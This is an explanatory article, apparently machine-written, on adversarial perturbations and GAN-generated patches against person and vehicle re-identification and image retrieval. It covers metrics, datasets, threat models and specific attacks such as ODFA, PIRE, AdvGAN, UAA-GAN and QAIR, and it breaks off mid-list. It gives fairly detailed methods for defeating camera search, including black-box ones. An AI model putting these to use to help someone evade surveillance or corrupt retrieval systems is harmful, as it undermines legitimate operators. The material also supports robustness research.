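# GAN-generated adversarial perturbations and patches against person and vehicle re-identification

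## How re-identification and generative adversarial networks work

Re-identification means finding a person or vehicle seen by one camera in images from other cameras. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) lists surveillance, smart cities and retail analytics among the applications of re-identification. A re-identification system works like a search engine. An operator supplies one image, the query, and the system sorts a store of other images, the gallery, by how closely each resembles the query.

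Suppose a camera at a station entrance records a man, and an operator wants to know where else he went. She compares his image with a gallery of images from the other cameras and looks at the first page of ranked results, say ten images. The search has worked if some of them show the man. An attacker who can alter the query image wants that page to show only strangers, while the query still looks to the operator like an ordinary camera image. The attacker doesn't change the gallery, so the true matches are still in the ranking, perhaps hundreds of places down. A search for a car works the same way.

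UAA-GAN and AP-GAN compute their alterations with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. UAA-GAN makes faint changes across the whole query image, while AP-GAN confines patches to a mask.

### From camera image to sorted list

Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification*, count five steps in building a system: collect video, cut out the people in it, label which images show the same person, train a network, and retrieve. Once the network exists, a search goes like this:

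1. A detector finds the person in the video frame, and the system crops the frame to a rectangle around them. Most research starts from ready-made crops.
2. The system scales the crop to a fixed size, often 256 by 128 pixels for a person, and passes it through a network. A convolutional network turns the crop into a stack of grids, the feature maps. Each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears, and how strongly.
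3. Pooling reduces each grid to a single number, for instance its largest value or its average. The resulting list of numbers is the feature vector.
4. The system computes the distance between the query's feature vector and that of every gallery image. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. If the system first scales all vectors to length 1, both distances give the same order.
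5. The system sorts the gallery, smallest distance first.

*Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced UAA-GAN, describes using the same procedure for landmark photographs and faces.

If f is the network and d is the distance, the search succeeds when d(f(query), f(true match)) is smaller than d(f(query), f(stranger)) for every true match and every stranger in the gallery. Only the order of the distances affects the list, so a true match can be far from the query and still come first if everyone else is farther.

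Training is supposed to produce this arrangement, and the usual recipe adds up two losses. The first treats every person in the training set as a class and penalises the network for naming the wrong one. The second, the triplet loss, takes an anchor image a, another image p of the same person, and an image n of someone else, and computes

max(0, d(f(a), f(p)) − d(f(a), f(n)) + α).

The loss is zero when the stranger is farther from the anchor than the match by at least the margin α. If α is 0.3, the match is at distance 0.5 and the stranger is at 0.6, the loss is 0.2, so training moves the match closer to the anchor and the stranger farther away.

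The people a system meets in use are almost never the people in its training set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, give this as the reason why re-identification is a ranking problem and not a classification problem: real-world identities are endless, and the benchmarks imitate this by keeping the training and test identities apart. The classes from training are therefore useless at search time. What remains is the feature vector, which has to put two images of a new person close together although the network has never seen that person. Wang and colleagues call such tasks open-set. (Ye and colleagues use the same word for something else, a search in which the query person may be missing from the gallery altogether.)

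New cameras make re-identification difficult, as do new people. CLIP-ReID, which starts from a model trained on pairs of images and captions, has a published mean average precision of 0.896 on the Market-1501 dataset. Balasubramanian tested a version trained on a different dataset, MSMT17, and measured 0.506 on Market-1501 without any attack.

### Scoring the list

Nearly every experiment uses two measures, rank-k accuracy and mean average precision (mAP). Rank-k accuracy is the share of queries with at least one true match among the first k results. mAP also accounts for the ranks of the other true matches. For a query with K true matches in the gallery, the precision P(r) is the share of the first r results that are true matches. Average precision is the sum of P(r) over every rank r that holds a true match, divided by K, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries.

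If a query has two true matches and they are ranked 1 and 2, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1 and 2/2, so the average precision is 1. At ranks 4 and 5, the precisions are 1/4 and 2/5, and the average precision falls to (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.325. The table gives two more cases.

| Ranks of the two true matches | Average precision | True match in first 1 | in first 5 | in first 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
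| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 and 50 | 0.520 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 and 5 | 0.325 | no | yes | yes |
| 11 and 12 | 0.129 | no | no | no |

An attack that moves the matches from ranks 1 and 2 to ranks 4 and 5 cuts rank-1 accuracy for this query from 1 to 0 but leaves rank-5 accuracy unchanged. The operator at the station would still find the man she is looking for. If the attacker wants no matches on the first page of ten results, the relevant measure is rank-10 accuracy. The attack in the last row achieves that goal, even though average precision is still well above zero. Papers that report only rank-1 accuracy or only mAP don't show whether any matches remain on that page.

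### The datasets

- Market-1501 holds 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University. (Zhao and colleagues print 32,688.) Researchers train on 751 of the people and test on the other 750.
- DukeMTMC-reID holds 36,411 images of 1,404 people from eight cameras at Duke University, half of the people for training and half for testing.
- MSMT17 is larger and more varied, with 126,441 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors, at different times and in different weather.
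- VeRi-776 is the usual set for vehicles, with images from urban surveillance video.
- Oxford5K and Paris6K are sets of landmark photographs, 5,062 and 6,412 images, each with 55 queries. They test image retrieval in general, and Zhao and colleagues use them alongside the person datasets.

The images in DukeMTMC-reID come from DukeMTMC, a set of videos that Duke researchers recorded in March 2014, with about 2,000 students in view. Duke took the public website down on 25 April 2019. In The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), a university spokesman explained that the ethics board had approved recording in a defined indoor space, with access on request, but the researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on an open website. He said there were no plans to reopen the site.

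Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, found in October 2020 that the derived set DukeMTMC-reID was still freely available despite the withdrawal, and counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or one of its derivatives. Kellenberger, in *About Datasets*, a support page for conference authors, advises against using withdrawn datasets, names this one, and forbids reviewers to demand comparisons on it. Researchers still use it. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) lists it among the typical benchmarks, and new results on it appeared as recently as September 2026. Many of the attack experiments also use it, so an account of them has to include it.

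### Global and part-based networks

The simplest feature extractor makes one vector for the whole image. The common choice is ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, usually trained further on re-identification data. This is called a global-feature network because every number in its vector summarises the entire image, so a small distinguishing detail such as a badge or a shoe can get lost.

Part-based networks keep some of the spatial layout. PCB (Part-based Convolutional Baseline) cuts the feature maps into horizontal stripes, pools each stripe separately and trains a classifier on each, so that separate parts of the vector roughly correspond to the head, torso and legs. MGN (Multiple Granularity Network) combines a global vector with vectors from several coarser and finer divisions of this kind. The stripes work as long as people stand upright and fill the crop in about the same way.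 Ye and colleagues note that heavy occlusion and background clutter disrupt them. Stripes are also less suited to objects that are not shaped like a standing person.

Zhao and colleagues tested ResNet50 and MGN on unaltered Market-1501 queries. ResNet50 reached an mAP of 0.722 and a rank-1 accuracy of 89.5%, while MGN reached 0.870 and 94.5%. These are the two kinds of network that UAA-GAN attacked in 2019, and both are now old. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026) traces the later move to vision transformers, which split an image into small patches and relate every patch to every other, and to models trained jointly on images and text.

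As a recent example of re-identification accuracy, *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 0.923 on Market-1501, 0.798 on MSMT17, 0.850 on DukeMTMC-reID and 0.878 on VeRi-776. Its network starts from DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and picks out local details without fixed stripes. The stored vector has 4,608 numbers, compared with 768 for the whole-image version. These scores are all for clean queries, and a higher score on clean queries is not evidence of better resistance to altered ones.

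### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong output. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on image classifiers. In re-identification, the attacker alters the query so that the system ranks the gallery incorrectly.

The classic way to find such an alteration is to use the network's gradient. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value slightly would increase the error. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel once, by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the error. Its iterative version takes many smaller steps and clips the result after each. Both methods compute a new perturbation for every image, whereas a universal perturbation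 is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image.

To keep the change small, the attacker works under a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. If x is the original image and x̃ the altered one, then

|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Zhao and colleagues set the budget ε to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel value of 0.40 can end up anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50. The same budget is 25.5 on the other common scale, 0 to 255. A budget of 8 on that scale is only about 0.03 on the first, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing its scale.

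The budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not the pattern those changes form. A regular grid of changes of 0.1 on a plain jacket stays within the budget but is easy to see. Zhao and colleagues say they added a GAN because a numerical cap alone does not keep the altered image looking natural. An adversarial patch, by contrast, may be strong and visible but has to stay within one region of the image.

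### The generator and the discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the GAN in 2014. It consists of two networks with opposed objectives: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that scores images. Training drives the discriminator's score towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. In the original design, the generator produces an image from random numbers. In a conditional GAN, it also receives other input, which in the attacks is the query image. The generator then outputs a perturbation to add to the query, or a patch to place on it.

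(Re-identification researchers had already been using GANs for a harmless purpose, to make extra training images of people, and some papers with "GAN" in the title are about that.)

The two networks take turns training. Zhao and colleagues draw a batch of real images and hold the generator fixed while it makes altered versions of them. The discriminator scores both sets, and the researchers update its weights to move the scores for real and altered images apart. They then hold the discriminator fixed while it scores the altered images again, and update the generator's weights to raise those scores. They repeat both steps with the next batch.

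The original GAN measured the discriminator's errors with cross-entropy, a loss built on logarithms. Zhao and colleagues use the least-squares loss, a later variant that makes training more stable. With D(x) for the discriminator's score of a real image, D(x̃) for its score of an altered one, and E for the average over images, the discriminator minimises

L_D = E[(D(x) − 1)²] + E[D(x̃)²],

and the generator minimises

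L_G = E[(D(x̃) − 1)²].

If the discriminator gives a real image 0.8 and an altered one 0.3, its loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and the generator's loss is 0.49. If the generator then improves until its images score 0.7, its loss falls to 0.09 and the discriminator's rises to 0.53, which leaves more error for the discriminator's next update to correct. When real and altered images are impossible to tell apart, the discriminator minimizes its loss by scoring every image 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5.

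These two formulas do not involve re-identification. A generator that returned every query unchanged would be undetectable but harmless. To produce an attack, the designer must add a second term to the generator's objective, the attack loss, which rewards moving the query's feature vector. The two terms conflict because the changes that move the vector furthest tend to be ones a discriminator can detect.

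## Why a search that ranks by feature distance can be misled

An attack on an image classifier has an obvious goal. The classifier sorts images into a fixed set of classes, and the attacker pushes an image across the boundary between two of them. A re-identification search doesn't use the training classes, so all the attacker can change is distances. Zhao and colleagues write the problem as moving the query's feature vector as far as the budget allows from where it started:

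maximise d(f(x), f(x̃)) within the budget ε,

where x̃ also has to remain a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This requires the query and the network, but no labels and no access to the gallery.

An attacker who has other images can change relative distances instead. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) calls these images guides. The attacker moves the query's vector away from pushing guides, which show the same person as the query, and towards pulling guides, which show someone else.

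### How far the query has to move

Suppose the man's nearest true match is at distance 0.5 from the query and the nearest stranger is at 0.8. If the query's vector moves by m, the distance to the match grows by at most m, and the distance to the stranger shrinks by at most m. The stranger can therefore rank above the match only if 0.5 + m exceeds 0.8 − m, which requires m to be greater than 0.15, half the gap. Any movement beyond 0.15 is enough if it is directly away from the match and directly towards the stranger.

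Training does little to make the gap between same-identity and different-identity distances large, because the triplet loss stops widening it once it reaches the margin α. Neither of the two usual losses measures how far the feature vector moves when the pixels change slightly.

In other directions the query has to move farther. Bouniot and colleagues point out that a push can send the vector into a part of the feature space with no strangers, where the true matches can stay on top even though they are all farther away than before. To clear the first page of true matches, the attacker needs at least ten strangers closer than the nearest true match, so displacing the original results isn't enough. *QAIR* (2021), an attack on image search engines, shows failed cases in which other relevant images replaced the original top results, as if the search at the station returned a new page of images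 of the same man.

The attacker usually hasn't seen the true matches in the gallery, and the triangle inequality explains why this is not much of an obstacle. If g is an image of the man that the attacker has, and p is one that the attacker has never seen, then

d(f(x̃), f(p)) ≥ d(f(x̃), f(g)) − d(f(p), f(g)).

If the attacker moves the query to a distance of 1.2 from the guide g, and p is 0.3 from g, then p is at least 0.9 from the altered query. The better the network groups images of the same person, the more reliably moving the query away from one of them moves it away from all of them. The guide can even be the unaltered query.

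Pulling does not guarantee this, since a vector can move closer to one wrong identity and still be close to the true matches. Bouniot and colleagues note that the attack in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019), which pulls a query towards one chosen target image, lowers mAP only slightly.

### Why tiny changes add up

So far this only says how far the vector has to move, and not why changes too faint to notice can move it that far. A deliberately oversimplified model helps here. Assume that one number z in the feature vector is a plain weighted sum of the n pixel values:

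z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Over very small changes, a real network behaves roughly like a linear one. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change increases z, and the total increase is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), or εwn if all the weights have the same size w. Random noise of the same strength also changes every pixel by ε, but with random signs, so most of the effects cancel and z typically changes by about εw√n.

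The aligned change is therefore larger by a factor of √n. A colour image of 256 by 128 pixels has 256 × 128 × 3 = 98,304 pixel values, so √n is about 314. With weights of 0.001 and a budget of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, the aligned changes move z by 2.9 and the random ones by about 0.009.

The figure of 314 is an upper limit. If only a tenth of the pixels had nonzero weight, it would fall to 99. A real feature vector also has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Random noise moves all of them a little, while the attacker has to find one perturbation that works for the whole vector, which narrows the difference further. Because a real network is nonlinear, the best signs also change as the image changes, so iterative attacks recompute the gradient after every small step. This simplified model still explains why random noise has little effect at a strength where a computed perturbation ruins the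 search.

The sensitivity that lets an attacker make an image harder to find can also be used to make it easier to find. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) alters an image by gradient descent so that its vector lies closer to the code under which an index stores it, which helps a search find copies of the image.

### No gradient at the starting point

An attacker who writes down the objective above and takes a gradient step from the original image gets nowhere. Take the squared Euclidean distance between the altered and the original vector, with δ for the perturbation:

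S(δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

The gradient of the squared feature distance S = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² with respect to δ is 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the feature vector with respect to the pixels. At δ = 0 the two feature vectors are equal, so the gradient is zero for any network. The distance is at its minimum there, and the gradient doesn't show which direction would increase it fastest. The fast gradient sign method, which steps along the sign of the gradient, therefore leaves the image unchanged. For example, if f(x) were 3x, S would be 9δ² and its slope 18δ, which is 0 at δ = 0 but 0.18 at δ = 0.01.

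So the attacker has to start somewhere else. Adding a little random noise to the image first is enough to get a usable slope. A generator needs no special step, because a newly initialised network outputs small non-zero values, so the altered query already differs from the original at the first training step. A reference image also works, because the distance from x to a different image g is not at a minimum at x and so has a slope there.

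Cosine distance has the same flat spot, because the cosine curve is level where the angle θ between the two vectors is 0.

### Attacks that compute each step from the gradient

Researchers had several attacks on ranking by feature distance before or alongside the first generator-based ones. The measurements date from 2018 to 2020 and cover convolutional networks, so we can't infer from them how large a perturbation a current vision transformer would withstand.

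*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the most direct attack on feature distance. It discards the loss used to train the network and takes gradient steps on the distance itself. Reversing the roles in the station example, it leaves the query clean and alters the gallery images, using the query as the reference. The geometry is the same because distance is symmetric, but the attacker controls many more images.

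An attack with full access to the network lowered the mAP of a ResNet50 on Market-1501 from 0.775 to 0.004 in about six small steps, with a perturbation budget of 5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The mean distance between queries and their true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. A single large step lowered the mAP only to 0.071.

Bai and colleagues also ran the iterative method in its usual form, against the network's class predictions, and the mAP afterward was still 0.529. This attack pushes an image across a class boundary, which the search does not use. Two images can cross that boundary together and stay close to each other in feature space.

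Bouniot and colleagues proposed attacks for the two extremes of how many images an attacker might have. Their Self Metric Attack uses only the image being attacked. It adds random noise within the budget, then repeatedly steps to increase the distance from the original image, clipping the result each time. The Furthest-Negative Attack uses every available image of the person as a pushing guide. It also finds the identity whose average vector is farthest from the query's and uses that identity's images as pulling guides.

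On Market-1501, for a ResNet50 trained as a classifier and searched by Euclidean distance, the Self Metric Attack lowered mAP from 0.760 to 0.023. A metric attack that pushed features away from one guide image lowered it to 0.032, so the extra image brought no advantage. The Furthest-Negative Attack lowered it to 0.005. When Bouniot and colleagues tested its pulling and pushing components separately, pulling was more effective only at budgets of 5 or more on the 0 to 255 scale, and the combination was more effective than either at every budget. This fits the geometry, since a small budget can't move the feature vector far enough for a distant target to matter.

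Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, chose an artificial target, the point exactly opposite the original vector. Their opposite-direction feature attack (ODFA) scales both vectors to length 1 and minimises

‖f(x̃)/‖f(x̃)‖ + f(x)/‖f(x)‖‖².

If the attack moved the query's feature vector to its exact opposite, the query's cosine similarity to every gallery image would change sign. A true match at 0.8 would drop to −0.8 and a stranger at 0.1 only to −0.1, reversing the whole ranking. The attack can't reach that opposite point on the network that Zheng and colleagues used, so the point only gives it a direction to move in. They take the feature vector from the last pooling layer of ResNet50, which averages values after the network has set any negative ones to zero. None of the numbers in the vector can be negative, so the angle between two such vectors can't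 exceed 90 degrees.

With a perturbation budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, ODFA reduced rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 88.6% to below 1% and rank-10 accuracy from 97.0% to 2.9%. The best attack on the class predictions reduced rank-1 accuracy to 4.9% but left rank-10 accuracy at 14.3%. An operator who looks at the top ten results would therefore find the right person in about one search in 35 under ODFA, compared with one in seven under the class-prediction attack. The part-based network PCB held up better, with ODFA lowering its rank-1 accuracy from 92.7% to 34.0% at the same budget.

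ODFA also has a weakness at its starting point. With both feature vectors scaled to length 1, its objective equals 2 + 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the original and perturbed features. This function is flat at θ = 0, where the attack starts. The gradient Zheng and colleagues give is nonzero there because it leaves out the effect of the scaling. Bouniot and colleagues tested ODFA on a ResNet50 trained with the triplet loss. It lowered mAP from 0.677 to 0.257 under Euclidean distance, but only from 0.672 to 0.630 under cosine distance. The flat start would explain this difference, since the unscaled Euclidean distance to −f(x) has a slope at the original image. The Self Metric Attack, which starts from noise, brought mAP below 0.002 under both distances.

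PIRE (Perturbations for Image Retrieval Error) applies the self-distance objective to landmark photographs. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019) start from a random perturbation, increase the squared distance with the Adam optimiser, and clip the perturbation to a budget after each step. The resulting changes are so small that they would vanish when the image is saved with 8 bits per colour value, so the first version of PIRE multiplies them by 10, which exceeds the budget and leaves visible artefacts. A refined version enlarges them only enough to survive rounding.

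With whole-image queries on Oxford5K, refined PIRE lowered mAP from 0.744 to 0.180 after 200 steps and to 0.023 after 500. Gaussian noise that degraded the images about as much left mAP at 0.71. The perturbation is more visible after the longer run, with structural similarity, a measure of image quality that is 1 for an identical copy, at 0.754 after 200 steps and 0.687 after 500.

PIRE's effect also depends on image size. When Liu and colleagues cropped the queries to the landmark, mAP was 0.784 for clean queries and 0.039 after PIRE. Shrinking the altered queries to 80% of their size raised mAP to 0.414, and shrinking them to 50% raised it to 0.559, not far below the 0.651 for clean queries at that size. Enlarging them to 150% raised it only to 0.161. Going by the linear model, this may be because shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so changes with opposite signs cancel, while enlarging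 mostly preserves the pattern. A person re-identification system rescales every crop before it reaches the network, so an attack that ignores this step may lose much of its effect.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, look instead for a universal perturbation, one pattern for every query. They sort 6,403 landmark images into clusters by their feature vectors and use the clusters as substitutes for labels. This provides reference points, so the pattern can start at zero. They then compare three losses:

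- The label-wise loss trains a classifier on the clusters and pushes images out of their cluster.
- The pair-wise loss is a triplet loss with the roles exchanged. It moves the query closer to an image from the farthest cluster than to one from its own.
- The list-wise loss attacks the whole ranking. It uses a standard ranking score that gives more weight to the top of the list. Ranks jump and have no gradient, so Li, Ji and colleagues approximate one from pairs of images, each weighted by how much the score would change if the two swapped places.

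They tested six networks on the Oxford and Paris landmark sets and averaged the relative drop over several measures. The list-wise loss reduced performance by 48% to 68%, depending on the network, and the label-wise loss by 15% to 62%. For a ResNet101 on Oxford5K, mAP fell from 0.862 to 0.317 with the list-wise loss and to 0.685 with the label-wise one. So a single fixed pattern does a lot of damage, though less than PIRE's image-by-image search did on a similar network. (PIRE has no fixed final budget, so the comparison is loose.)

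Li, Ji and colleagues dealt with the size problem by randomly resizing the images and the pattern during training. On one network based on VGG, an older convolutional design, training at a single small size caused a 26% drop, while training at random sizes caused a 64% drop.

### Is retrieval harder to attack than classification?

Zhao and colleagues argue that retrieval systems are harder to attack than classifiers, for two reasons. First, a classifier's final layers react strongly to small changes at key points of an object, whereas a retrieval system compares pooled global features, and pooling smooths out local changes. Second, retrieval lacks the labels that an attacker can use to choose the direction of a perturbation against a classifier.

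The second reason is now much weaker, because PIRE and the Self Metric Attack use no labels, and the Self Metric Attack did slightly better than an attack with a labelled guide.

Ordinary classifiers also use pooling, which weakens the pooling argument. In the ResNet50 that Zheng and colleagues attacked, the class scores are a linear function of the same pooled vector that the search uses. Average pooling dilutes a change confined to one corner of the image, but a perturbation that covers the whole image alters every cell of the grid, and the average adds up the changes. With max pooling, one strongly activated cell can determine the output, so even a local change may be enough. The universal perturbation also transfers between kinds of pooling. A pattern that Li, Ji and colleagues computed for a ResNet101 with generalised-mean pooling, a compromise between average and maximum, reduced performance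 by 68% both on that network and on the version with max pooling.

Still, some evidence suggests that attacking retrieval takes a larger perturbation budget than attacking classification. Zheng and colleagues ran the same attacks on person search in Market-1501 and on classification in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of searches with a correct first result for Market-1501 and the percentage of correct first predictions for CIFAR-10. The class attack uses the iterative gradient method against the predicted class.

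| Budget ε (scale 0 to 255) | Market-1501, class attack | Market-1501, ODFA | CIFAR-10, class attack | CIFAR-10, ODFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 88.6 | 88.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 15.5 | 57.0 |
| 4 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
| 8 | 28.1 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 10.9 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

At a budget of 2, the classifier mostly fails, while the person search is barely affected. At 16, ODFA defeats both. The comparison is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels and the network is smaller, but a difference in this direction is plausible. A classifier fails when one wrong class outscores the right one, whereas a person search fails at rank 1 only when a stranger is closer to the query than every true match in the gallery, and at rank 10 only when ten strangers are.

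## What the attacker is assumed to know

Most of the gradient attacks on feature distance start with a copy of the target network. Someone who wants to stay out of a station's search results usually has no such copy, so the attacks' results apply to him only if he could get what the researchers had. A threat model lists these assumptions, and for re-identification, five questions cover most of them.

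1. What does the attacker want? Usually he wants evasion, a first page without any true match. He may instead want the search to take him for one chosen person. That demands more, because the query's vector has to reach a particular region of the feature space and not just leave one.
2. Which image can he alter? Most attacks alter the query. Bai and colleagues altered the gallery instead, and *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* names the corruption of stored images as an open problem for attacks that aim at a target. A pattern printed on clothing ends up in both places, because every camera that films the wearer records it.
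3. What may he change? It may be every pixel within a budget ε, or only the pixels inside a mask. A digital change also requires access to the image file after the camera has recorded it and before the search begins.
4. What does he know of the target network? He may have its architecture and weights, or only some of its parts. He may see nothing but its output, which could be feature vectors, a ranked list of images, or nothing at all.
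5. What data does he have? He may need images to train a generator or a surrogate model, and perhaps labels.

Zhao and colleagues describe UAA-GAN as needing only a small number of unlabelled images. For landmark search, they trained it on either 1,691 landmark photographs or 2,000 random images from ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, and the two versions did similar damage. But for person re-identification, they used the training sets of Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID, the same images the target networks had learned from. An outsider would rarely have a private system's training images.

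### AdvGAN and the semi-white-box setting

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target network throughout and uses it for every new image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents AdvGAN, a two-stage attack on image classifiers designed to avoid this repeated access.

In the training stage, the generator G receives an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) goes to a discriminator and to the target classifier. The generator's objective has three parts:

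L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge.

L_adv is low when the classifier assigns the altered image to the attacker's target class. L_GAN is low when the discriminator classifies that image as real. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which penalises a perturbation only when its length exceeds a limit c. If c is 2, a perturbation of length 1.5 has no penalty and one of length 2.5 has a penalty of 0.5. The weights α and β scale L_GAN and L_hinge.

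In the second stage, the attacker passes a new image through the trained generator once and adds the output to the image, no longer needing the classifier or the discriminator. Xiao and colleagues measured less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately. These times exclude training the generator.

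In the semi-white-box setting, the attacker needs access to the target network only while training the generator. During training he has the architecture and all the parameters, as in any white-box attack. Someone who obtains a system's model file for long enough to train a generator can keep making adversarial queries after losing the file. If the operator then replaces the network, the attack's success depends on whether it transfers to the new network, which the generator was not trained on.

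Besides improving how the images looked, the discriminator raised AdvGAN's success rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 91.1% without its loss term to 98.3% with the full objective.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who never gets the weights. He sends images to the classifier, records its outputs, and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them (distillation). He then trains the generator against the surrogate. In the static version, he builds the surrogate once, from ordinary images. In the dynamic version, he repeatedly updates the generator, sends its altered images to the real classifier, and corrects the surrogate wherever its outputs differ from the classifier's.

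Against a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, AdvGAN's success rate was 99.3% with access to the weights, 81.8% with dynamic distillation and 13.3% with static distillation. The static surrogate was trained to match the classifier on ordinary images, but the attack depends on how both networks respond to altered ones. Xiao and colleagues write that the black-box attack does not rely on transfer, which seems too strong because the generator still trains on a surrogate and has to fool a different network.

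### Could the architecture stay a "black box"?

The two GAN attacks on retrieval use the same two stages, but Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim for UAA-GAN, that the target's architecture "could remain a black box" because the attack needs only the distance function and the feature vectors. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) repeat the claim for patches in *AP-GAN*, but elsewhere in the paper they call their attack semi-white-box.

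Both papers use the attack loss

L = max(d(f(x), f(x′)) + m − d(f(x), f(x̃)), 0),

where x′ is another image from the training batch and m is a margin. Feature vectors are indeed enough to compute its value. If x′ is at distance 0.9 from the query, the altered query is at 0.4 and m is 1, the loss is 1.5.

To train the generator, however, the attacker has to know how a change in each of its weights θ would change the loss. By the chain rule, that is

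∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂f(x̃)) · J · (∂x̃/∂θ),

where J is again the matrix of derivatives of the feature vector with respect to the pixels. The attacker can compute the factor on the left from the feature vectors, and the one on the right from his own generator. J depends on every layer of the target network. Software normally handles it by passing the error backwards through the network's weights, and a service that returned only f(x̃) would not allow this.

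The attacker could estimate the missing part by changing one pixel value at a time and requesting a new feature vector. For a crop of 256 by 128 pixels, that would take 98,304 requests. UAA-GAN trains on batches of 256 person images, so a single training step would take about 25 million requests. Testing random directions would take fewer requests but give a noisier estimate. It would be more practical to train a surrogate model to reproduce the feature vectors, much as AdvGAN's distillation reproduces class outputs, and pass the error backwards through the surrogate.

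Either plan would be a real black-box attack, but neither paper carries out either plan. Both papers train the generator by gradient descent against networks built from publicly released code. The claim holds only in the sense that the method isn't tied to one architecture. It should work with any network that the attacker can run and differentiate.

### When part of the system is unknown

An attacker may know only part of a system. For example, a company could build its search on a public network but keep its choice of pooling and image size secret. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack: Query with a Flower to Retrieve the Tower* studies this case, with privacy as the motive. A user wants to find copies of a private photograph without showing it to the search engine, so she alters a picture of a flower until it returns the same results as the photograph would.

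The attack assumes full access to the convolutional layers. It minimises the difference between the features of the altered flower and those of the hidden target, plus a penalty for changing the flower too much. If the pooling is unknown, matching one pooled vector may not be enough, so one version of the attack instead makes the altered flower's histogram of values match the target's for each feature map. Average and maximum pooling both ignore the positions of values, so equal histograms give equal results under either.

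On a set of Paris landmark photographs, the histogram version came within 0.8 points of the hidden target's mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100, for all five pooling methods tested. A version that matched only generalised-mean pooling lost 4.4 points when the system used average pooling.

Image size caused more trouble. With a ResNet18 and images reduced to 512 pixels, the histogram attack fell 20.7 points short of the target's 49.7. Blurring the image slightly during optimisation reduced the shortfall to 11.9 points, because it keeps the attack from relying on fine detail that resizing destroys.

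When the convolutional layers were also unknown, the attack almost completely failed to impersonate a chosen person. Images optimised on AlexNet and ResNet18 together, then tested on VGG16, reached an mAP of 6.6, compared with 54.0 for the real target. This doesn't show that evasion would fail, since a query can be far from both the chosen target and its own true matches.

Each of these images must be optimised separately, which took 1.9 to 68.4 seconds on one graphics processor, depending on the loss. A trained generator needs one forward pass per image.

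### Learning from the search results

*QAIR* assumes no access to the network. The attacker submits an image and sees the ranked results, without distances or labels. The attack succeeds when none of the original top K results remain in the new top K.

Counting how many of the original results remain in the list gives the attacker little guidance, because most small changes to the image leave the count unchanged. *QAIR* therefore gives each rank i a weight wᵢ proportional to 2^(K−i) − 1, with the weights summing to 1. For each original result still in the list, the loss adds the product of the weights for its old and new ranks.

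With K = 3, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the list is unchanged, the loss is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If the first result moves to second place and the second drops off the list, the loss falls to 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Demoting a result now counts as progress even if it stays on the list.

The attacker then tries a small step in some direction, submits the image again, and moves along that direction or against it, depending on whether the loss fell. Random directions are a poor choice among tens of thousands of pixel values. *QAIR* takes its directions from the gradient of a surrogate model, which the attacker trains on the search engine's own answers:

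1. He submits any image and picks 10 of the 1,000 results, evenly spaced down the list.
2. He submits those 10, picks 10 results from each, and does the same once more. This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries.
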